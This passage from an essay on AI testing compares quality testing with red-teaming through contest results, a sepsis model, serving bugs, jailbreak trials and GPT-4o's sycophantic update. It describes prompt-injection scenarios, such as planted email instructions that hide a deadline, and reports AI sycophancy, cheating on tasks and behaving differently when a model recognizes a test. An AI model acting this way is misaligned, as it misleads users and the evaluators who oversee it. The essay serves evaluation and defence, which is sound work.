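These rates don't measure the danger in ordinary use. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn, while a real attacker may be able to respond to what the agent does. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and in the one direct comparison, reasoning made Kimi K2 somewhat more resistant.

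A single model's results can also differ sharply between settings. VentureBeat summarized figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, but a company can't assume that a clean result in one product will hold in another built on the same model.

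Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their contest because fixed tests go out of date quickly. The contest had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site for agents with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

### Rare failures and missing requirements

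Some failures happen without an attacker but are too rare to show up in a test sample. Testers of ordinary software can look for such failures by reading the code and trying the unusual cases they find in it, such as a product returned on day thirty.

A language model has no such code for the tester to read. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* says that vulnerabilities in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as an incorrect permission, while an AI failure may come from a particular piece of data whose effect appears only later. For example, an old notice about a sixty-day Christmas promotion might still be among the shop's documents. The assistant might ignore it for months, then promise sixty days to the first customer who mentions the promotion by name. Testers could find this by checking the documents but would have little chance of finding it by sampling conversations.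 The paper recommends developing tests specifically for rare cases, but says it is often unclear how to look for them.

A larger sample doesn't help when a requirement is missing. For example, a customer might tell the assistant that she is in debt and can't stop buying clothes, and the assistant might reply politely, give her the correct deadline and recommend a matching scarf. That reply would meet every requirement the shop wrote, and if the shop also measures sales, it may count the conversation as a particularly good one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* lists harm to mental health among the risks that AI adds, and notes that traditional security teams mainly consider harm to organizations. A security red team might therefore miss this failure too.

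In one scenario from the second contest, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing obviously wrong, and a tester who judged only whether the summary was clear and accurate about the emails it mentioned would pass it. In the attempts where Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also met the contest's concealment and related criteria about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Opus 4.5.

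It is hard to think of such a harm before a customer suffers it, but once someone has, it can become a requirement. The shop could forbid the assistant from recommending products to customers who mention debt, and testers could then measure how often it breaks that rule.

### Adding hostile inputs to the standard tests

Quality testers can add attacks to their test suites. Security is one of the nine characteristics in the ISO/IEC quality model, and fuzzing and robustness tests are established software-testing methods. On this view, the failures described above show only that many test suites are too narrow.

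This is largely right for known attacks. The organizers of both contests turned successful attacks into stored test sets. The first set contains 4,700 attacks, and with a single attempt per behavior, most models failed on between 20% and 60% of behaviors. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679 attacks and reran them on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is useful evidence of improvement, and collecting it did not require recruiting another 464 people.

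Fuzzing also helps, particularly with the code around the model, but it is less likely to find an attack that depends on a convincing lie. For example, adding random spelling mistakes to a request for a late refund won't turn it into a false claim to be the store manager.

A stored set of attacks is a much weaker test when attackers can choose different ones. None of the stored attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5, so a tester with only those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Contestants who attacked it directly broke it in more than a third of the scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The value of a stored set therefore depends heavily on which systems its creators attacked to build it.

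Making the list longer may not help much. *PIArena* (2026) introduces a platform for comparing defenses and reports that a defense that does well on one set of tests often fails on others. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated. Publishing the list is also a problem because developers can train on it, so the organizers of the first contest planned to keep their leaderboard private.

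A more ambitious extension is to put an adaptive attacker into the test suite, as *AutoDojo* does, so that developers can run it after every change. This is still automated red-teaming, regardless of which department runs it, so it is a better argument for combining the two kinds of testing than for dropping red-teaming.

Automated attacks can also fail where people would succeed. On a selection of defenses and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defense and tests it with an adaptive attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defense, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defense could withstand adaptive attacks, and claims protection only against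 static ones.

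## Failures that red-teaming misses, and failures both miss

Attackers pass over errors that don't help them, and common mistakes seldom help. A red-teamer trying to get an improper refund from the shop's assistant has little reason to write down a wrong delivery date, even if the assistant gives wrong dates to thirty honest customers a day. If he does record the error, he still can't tell how often customers run into it.

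CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, objected that people still treat red-teaming as a guarantee of safety. When a company promises to red-team a model for safety, it means that it will try to measure how safe the model is, but many people take this to mean that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET wrote that red-teaming of language models can neither provide that guarantee nor quantify the risk. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do partly quantify the risk, but only from attackers who don't adapt. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* had raised a similar doubt a year earlier, asking in its subtitle whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater".

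The findings also depend on who the testers are. A company chooses its red team and scenarios by predicting what harm the model might do, so it may have nobody looking for a harm it didn't predict. If the shop expects fraud and hires fraud investigators, they probably won't notice that the assistant misunderstands customers who write in Spanish. CSET adds that testers may not resemble the ordinary users or highly skilled attackers they stand in for.

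Most exercises also test a model by itself, at one point in time. CSET gives the example of a hacker who gets help from a language model. How much he gains depends on his skill, the network he is attacking and how he uses the model, and testing the model alone reveals nothing about the network. A later change to the model or its safeguards can also make the results obsolete.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and attended three public red-teaming events. They found that red-teaming a generative model usually means sending prompts to a finished system. They want red teams to also examine the organization that builds the system and the society that will use it. One security practitioner told them, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." He saw his job as telling clients that they needed a risk assessment. Sending prompts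 to the shop's assistant will not reveal that nobody is assigned to read customer complaints about it.

The shop could address most of these criticisms by repeating the exercise after each change, including the order records and recruiting a wider range of testers. But it still wouldn't learn how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### A hospital alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

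In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers checked the model against 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 63%. The table compares the alerts with the patients' actual conditions.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one case. It was even less useful as a supplement to doctors' judgment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

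A red-teamer could have entered absurd blood pressures and perhaps got an absurd score, but would not have found that the model missed two-thirds of cases, because that figure comes from counting missed cases among ordinary patients.

Epic had also counted ordinary patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's figures looked better because it used a different test oracle. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis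 wasn't wrong and that they differed over the definition. But hospitals buy an alarm to catch sepsis their doctors would miss, which Epic's definition could not measure.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a company spokesperson said that the model now used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that had not existed when Epic developed the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, and the old one's from 65% to 84%.

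The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's setting. As Epic recommends, the results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version.

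### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Engineers eventually traced the problem to three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how the system spread traffic made the problem worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

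The other two bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic fixed or reversed the three changes on its own service between September 2 and September 16.

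Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers do spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks were slow to catch the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be right. The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the live service, where the routing error was. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

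Noise alone could have hidden the first bug for weeks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and all of those answers were wrong, the expected score would fall to about 79.4%. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 0.6 points would look like chance.

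The problem affected some users much more than the 0.8% figure indicates, because once the system had sent a customer's request to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

A red team would probably have done no better than the benchmarks. An adversarial prompt can't cause a routing error, and a tester looking for dangerous answers might dismiss a stray Thai word as a curiosity. Users' complaints prompted the investigation. Singh and colleagues trace this reliance on users to the mid-2000s, when software companies began releasing updates faster, testing less before launch and leaving the public to find more of the faults. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run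 quality checks continuously on the live service.

### What a clean result is worth

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be strong or the team may have stopped too early. Anthropic's trials of its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, show how hard it is to tell which. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list.

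| | Invited exercise | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days, February 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both results. In the public demo, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If it had closed the demo after five days, it would have had a second clean result.

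The two outcomes are compatible. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of effort, then by the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours still allows a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, we would expect the public demo to produce between three and four. If the true rate is one per 3,700 hours, as estimated from the demo, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%.

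The calculation is rough, because a skilled attacker gets further in an hour than a beginner, and people improve with practice. The exercises also differed in ways that could have affected the result. The invited testers faced two more questions than the demo participants, and their prototype refused many harmless requests, a problem Anthropic reduced in a later version. The demo participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, and Anthropic could update its defenses in the meantime.

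The invited exercise was still useful, since it gave evidence that an ordinary attacker was unlikely to break the prototype in an afternoon. But a company that reports a clean result should also report the hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours would produce none about 63% of the time, so the hours alone don't show that the successor is stronger than the version that failed in public.

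### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday, April 27, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

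OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update passed. Results on the stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered potential harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

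Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was misleading because flattery earns approval. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that her coat shrank because it was badly made, when she had washed it too hot. If the assistant agrees with her, she may give it five stars. A larger test would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion. User approval may also have contributed to the problem at OpenAI. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy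 in check.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But nobody had turned the requirement into a release test. The shop could write a metamorphic release test in which two customers send the same facts about a shrunken coat, one sounding certain that the shop is to blame and the other unsure. The assistant should give both the same verdict.

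The episode is weaker evidence about red-teaming, because OpenAI said it used red teams for frontier models and risky new products but did not mention one for this update. A red team told to look for flattery might have found it quickly, but one pretending to be criminals probably would not have, because a sycophantic model does harm by agreeing with people who have asked for nothing forbidden.

Testers may also feel that something is off about many harmless updates, so their unease is easier to trust in hindsight. A company that held back every such update would release very little. OpenAI promised to let these judgments block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. The second promise is easier to keep because a test score is harder to dismiss than a tester's impression. But somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can write a test for it, and the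 people who talked to the model for hours came closest to noticing this one.

### Models that recognize a test

Quality testers and red-teamers both assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Language models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which came from tests. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three leading developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result shows that models can recognize a test, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

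Evidence about behavior is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for example, push past a warning to show that it can finish the job.

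Telling a model that it was being tested made it look better in another experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. The line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls it very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's finding, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

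If recognizing a test can push a model's results either way, developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They need to measure the effect for each model and test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not doing so. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos 5.2 model for signs that it was treating an audit as a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, those signs were connected to a choice the model made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

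Researchers also disagree about how much to infer from a model's remarks that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts how an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A model that says nothing may still have recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of test awareness the researchers measured.

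Ordinary quality scores can be misleading too. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A right answer obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model would search for a customer.

The shop can make its tests less obvious by replaying real conversations with the names changed, instead of inventing customers with obviously fake names and addresses. It can also check a sample of live conversations, which avoids the problem of the model recognizing a test but finds harm only after it has affected a customer.

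### Harm that builds up slowly

Some harms appear only over many conversations. A customer might ask a clothing shop's AI assistant what to wear every morning, get sensible advice each time, and no longer trust her own taste after a year. A tester who graded each conversation would pass them all, and a two-week red-teaming exercise would end before the harm developed.

OpenAI gave a related explanation for its sycophantic update in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply just after reading it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its release checks. The company also said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice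 a year earlier.

Slow harm can affect many people and still be easy to miss in a trial. If a recurring model behavior harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. A trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61% chance of including none of the people affected, and a trial that lasted only a week might end before the harm began.

One remedy is to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the product, but this is difficult when the product keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a year-long study would have spanned several versions.

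Singh and colleagues describe an older red-teaming method, the pre-mortem, that doesn't require waiting. People assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. The shop's staff might imagine that two years from now the assistant has damaged the business, and someone might suggest that the clerks had stopped learning the returns policy because they could always ask the assistant. The shop could check this guess by giving the clerks a short quiz now and another in six months.

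## The argument for reserving red-teaming for high-stakes systems

Each kind of testing finds failures that the other misses, but few companies can afford to do both thoroughly for every system. One proposal is to test everything for quality and save red-teaming for the systems that could do the most harm. The case for it has four premises:

1. Skilled red-teaming is scarce and costly.
2. Its benefit rises with the severity of the harm a system could do and with an attacker's motive to cause it.
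3. Standard quality testing is enough where the stakes are low.
4. People can judge the stakes before they decide which tests to run.

So governments and business customers should require red-teaming only of high-stakes systems.

The conclusion is about what to require, and a company may choose to do more. The shop pays for improper refunds itself, so it already has a reason to look for tricks that produce them. A requirement matters more when somebody else bears the loss, such as a customer whose order history leaks.

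If the benefit of red-teaming rises gradually with the stakes, the amount done should rise gradually too. The conclusion that only high-stakes systems should be red-teamed needs a further premise, that below some level of stakes even the cheapest exercise costs more than it is worth.

### Who holds which version

Published arguments that only high-stakes systems should be red-teamed are hard to find. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, comes closest. It told NIST that the cost of red-teaming makes it "most appropriate for AI systems that pose significant risks". It also wanted any policy to acknowledge that companies can red-team internally, because red-teaming can expose confidential information. BSA's members would have to pay for any red-teaming the government required, so they have an interest in a rule that covers few systems.

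Other trade associations asked for more flexibility. ITI (2024), which represents large technology companies, wanted a system's risk level to determine how appropriate red-teaming is. SIIA (2024), whose members publish information and software, objected to a NIST draft that marked more than 315 actions as the minimum for managing generative AI. It argued that not every system needs all of these actions, and that some could burden small firms more than the benefits justify. However, SIIA objected to the list as a whole, not to red-teaming in particular.

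Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, also asked for burdens in proportion to a system's impact. They work at GovAI, an AI governance nonprofit, but were speaking for themselves. They suggested estimating impact roughly by the computing power used to train a model and the number of people its outputs affect. They wrote mainly about the most capable models, and wanted those red-teamed extensively, at several points in a model's life and with outside experts.

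In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) of the University of Bonn propose varying the depth of red-teaming by risk, without exempting any developer. They accept automated red-teaming for minimal-risk uses and call human-led exercises indispensable for high-risk ones. Their example of an automated method is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks to make it more resistant. This is closer to fixing a model than testing it, and a developer who did nothing else would not learn whether the model could withstand a new attack.

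Some organizations want red-teaming required at least for high-risk systems. Livesay (2024), in *MITRE policy group*, reports that a policy center at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, wanted agencies to require red-teaming of high-risk AI before buying it. Such a rule doesn't specify how to test other AI systems.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked in February 2024 for red-teaming guidance based on risk and tailored to each industry. When NIST later outlined its testing standard, the Chamber urged the agency to make adversarial evaluation "a foundational component rather than an optional appendix". The two requests are compatible, since a standard can make red-teaming central and still match the amount to the risk. But the second request fits poorly with reserving red-teaming for a few systems.

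In July 2025, while the European Commission was preparing guidance on the AI Act, BSA warned against treating every flexible tool as inherently high-risk in *EU: BSA Cautions Against Overbroad Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025). It wanted a system's intended purpose to remain the key factor in classification. A rule that combined this with BSA's earlier advice would not require red-teaming for most general office software.

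### Scarce experts and cheap attacks

There is decent evidence that red-teaming is expensive. ITI wrote in 2024 that there was no mature body of outside AI red-teamers, and that companies couldn't simply hand the job to their cybersecurity teams. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, by Forrester, which sells advice on the subject, puts the price between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for a full assessment. Majumdar and colleagues point out that after the attacks, an organization must also track the problems, rank them, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones, or the exercise is only for show.

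But an attack doesn't have to be sophisticated. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, lists "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system" as its second lesson. (Gradients are quantities from inside a model that an attacking program uses to adjust its input.) The false store manager only has to lie. Two of the shop's clerks could spend an afternoon trying to cheat the assistant, and they know more about refund fraud than most security consultants.

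Automation further weakens the premise. ITI expected that some forms of AI red-teaming might become automated, and the Microsoft paper's fourth lesson is that automation can help cover more of the risks. A program that makes thousands of attempts overnight costs much less than a team of experts making them by hand.

The usual reply is that someone still has to adapt the program to each system. Microsoft (2024) gave NIST the example of two assistants, one that summarizes sales tables and one that summarizes emails. Malicious instructions may be hidden in the material either one reads, but no single test input would make sense for both. Automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find, as Nasr and colleagues' contest showed.

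Skilled human attackers are still scarce, so it makes sense to send them where they can prevent the most harm. This supports reserving expensive exercises for high-stakes systems, roughly as the Bonn catalogue does. Scarcity is a poor reason, though, to excuse a small shop from having its own clerks spend an afternoon attacking its system.

### High stakes without an attacker

The second premise combines severity and motive, but often only one of them is present. Corrêa and Mönig list weather forecasting as a high risk for safety, a class for systems whose failure could injure or kill people, so their rules require human-led red-teaming for it. But storms don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in a forecasting model. Red-teamers could check whether somebody might tamper with the sensor readings, but a weather service has to compare its forecasts with the actual weather to find out how often the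 model misses storms.

Much the same is true of a medical predictor like the sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases. Its high stakes were a reason for better measurement more than for red-teaming, because nobody was trying to fool it. A hospital with money for one more test should have spent it on counting missed cases among its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis.

A rule based on severity alone could therefore send red teams to the wrong systems. In its 2024 comments, BSA said a system may be high-risk if it makes decisions that determine whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, healthcare or insurance. BSA gave this description when discussing impact assessments, but it also used the term "high-risk" when it recommended red-teaming. A program that screens tenants would qualify, although its worst fault might be that it rejects too many good applicants, a problem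 that calls for statistical analysis. Microsoft 365 Copilot probably wouldn't qualify because it doesn't make such decisions, even though it had a flaw that could have let an outsider steal company files with one email.

*Reality Check* (2025), by contrast, calls red-teaming especially valuable in healthcare, education and employment, where harms may be severe, emerge gradually or fall mostly on marginalized groups. It uses the term broadly, to include members of the public looking for "off-label" uses that experts wouldn't expect. For example, a nurse might use the sepsis alarm's score to decide which patient gets the last bed in intensive care. Such a use is well worth finding, and a table of missed cases wouldn't reveal it. Gradual harm is a weaker argument for red-teaming, because most exercises are too short to catch it. *Reality Check* also suggests combining red-teaming with field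 testing, to see whether the flaws that attackers find turn up in regular use.

A system can also gain adversaries later. Suppose insurers started paying hospitals more for patients with high sepsis scores. Hospitals would then have a motive to enter readings that raise the score, and the sepsis alarm would need red-teaming even though its software had not changed.

Severity can also be low when attackers have a strong motive. Suppose each improper refund costs the shop $80. If the false-manager trick spreads and produces ten refunds a day, the shop loses $800 a day, and in about a month it loses as much as Forrester's cheapest test costs. The assistant would still be low-stakes on most scales.

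A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a date check in the payment code would stop this without a red team. Corrêa and Mönig's position supports this reply, since they allow that a system with fail-safe mechanisms can count as minimal-risk. But the shop has to think of the check first, and a date check wouldn't protect vouchers or customers' order histories. Attacking the system for an afternoon is a good way to find out which checks are missing.

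### A writing tool that gains a mailbox

The third premise, that standard quality testing is enough where stakes are low, is most plausible for narrow systems. BSA's example of a low-risk system is one that predicts which fonts a document uses. If the worst such a system can do is name the wrong font, even a skilled attacker can't make it do more harm than that. Corrêa and Mönig similarly accept an ordinary held-out test for a harmless system with a very narrow job, but warn that such a test may not reveal the limits of a system that works in less predictable conditions.

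If "low stakes" means that even a system's worst failure would be tolerable, then it is nearly true by definition that nobody needs to search for that failure. But the worst failure can change even if nobody updates the tests.

Suppose the shop's clerks use a tool that makes emails more polite. A clerk pastes in a draft, reads the new version and sends it. Testers check that the tool keeps dates and amounts unchanged. An outsider has almost no way to attack it, because the clerk supplies the text and sees the result.

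The supplier then releases an update that lets the tool read the clerk's mailbox, so that it can match the tone of earlier messages and answer routine ones. Anyone who knows the clerk's address can now send text that the model will read, which could include hidden instructions to forward last month's invoices. The tool still passes every test it passed before, because it still makes emails more polite and keeps the dates and amounts.

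The effects of building a foundation model, a general model on which others build products, into a larger system are hard to assess on paper. CSET told NIST that people generally don't understand what new weaknesses arise when such a model joins a larger system and gets privileges there, and it wanted red-teaming to concentrate on those weaknesses. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination.

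The argument can cover the mailbox case if someone reassesses the stakes after each important change, but it is less clear which changes should count as important. BSA has asked the European Commission to define "substantial modification" and to clarify when someone has intentionally changed a system's intended purpose or core capabilities in a way that materially increases foreseeable risks. The writing tool's purpose has not changed, and the supplier could argue that reading old emails is only a convenience. If the rule depended mainly on purpose, the tool might keep its low rating.

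New permissions would be a better trigger for reconsidering the shop's tests than a change in the tool's purpose. Whether the purpose has changed is a matter of interpretation, but somebody has to click "allow" before the tool can open the mailbox.

The shop could also limit the damage by letting the tool write drafts but not send them. That would stop the forwarded invoices, though perhaps not every leak, since the Copilot flaw could send data out as soon as a reply appeared on screen. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by adding proper controls. The shop might let the tool see only the conversation it is answering and block anything the tool tries to load from outside. Somebody should then attack those controls, which is a much smaller job than attacking the whole tool.

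### Judging the stakes beforehand

The whole argument now depends on the fourth premise, that people can judge the stakes before they choose the tests. In some cases this is easy, as people can tell without red-teaming that a surgical robot is more dangerous than a font predictor.

However, a single system can have several ratings. Corrêa and Mönig list weather forecasting as a high risk for safety but a minimal risk for fairness, because it doesn't process sensitive personal information. A regulator could resolve this by using the highest rating.

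Harms that the rating leaves out are harder to correct for. Corrêa and Mönig rate text-to-image programs as a limited safety risk, meaning that failures might cause minor injuries or inconvenience. Their safety criteria exclude deliberate misuse because they think it should be banned. But people have already used generative AI to make child sexual abuse material and fake advertisements, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. A developer can't learn from a ban whether its image program would refuse such requests. Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's use of outside red-teamers to DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022, so the company evidently thought such programs were worth red-teaming.

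It also matters who judges whether a system is high-stakes. CDT (2024), a US nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in technology, cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 19% of organizations felt they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risks well. It also cited research in which even computer science graduate students struggled to identify the harms that particular systems might do. Companies also have a reason to rate their own products as low-stakes if doing so lets them avoid an expensive exercise. Singh and colleagues want public participation in red-teaming partly so that the concerns of affected communities shape it, and the same reasoning could support letting the public help decide which systems to red-team.

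Chatbots that children use are hard to rate in advance under any system. Some are companion chatbots, designed to behave like a friend or partner. Others are general assistants that adults use for recipes and spreadsheets, but that may also talk to a thirteen-year-old who wants to hurt himself. A rating based on the developer's intended purpose would probably reflect the everyday uses and overlook the risk to that child.

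In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed that November. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and says it trains ChatGPT to guide people in distress toward real-world support.

Allegations don't prove that OpenAI misjudged the stakes or that more red-teaming would have prevented harm. If they are true, though, the stakes depended heavily on who was using the product and their state of mind, which a description of the product's purpose would not have revealed. Red-teamers would then need to play a lonely teenager rather than a criminal, over weeks of conversation, and the developer would also need to measure what happens to real users.

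On the other hand, anyone can now foresee that children will use a popular chatbot. A developer that rates its product by foreseeable users rather than intended ones can recognize the high stakes without testing. The premise that stakes can be judged before testing therefore holds for familiar kinds of products, but it is less reliable for new kinds, whose users may be hard to predict.

### When only red-teaming can reveal the stakes

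The risks of a general-purpose model are harder to judge because its developer usually can't foresee what other companies will build with it or how they will modify it. CDT contrasts such models with a program built to scan résumés, which may carry a high risk of discrimination in hiring and a low risk of encouraging self-harm. For a foundation model considered apart from any particular use, both risks may be unknown.

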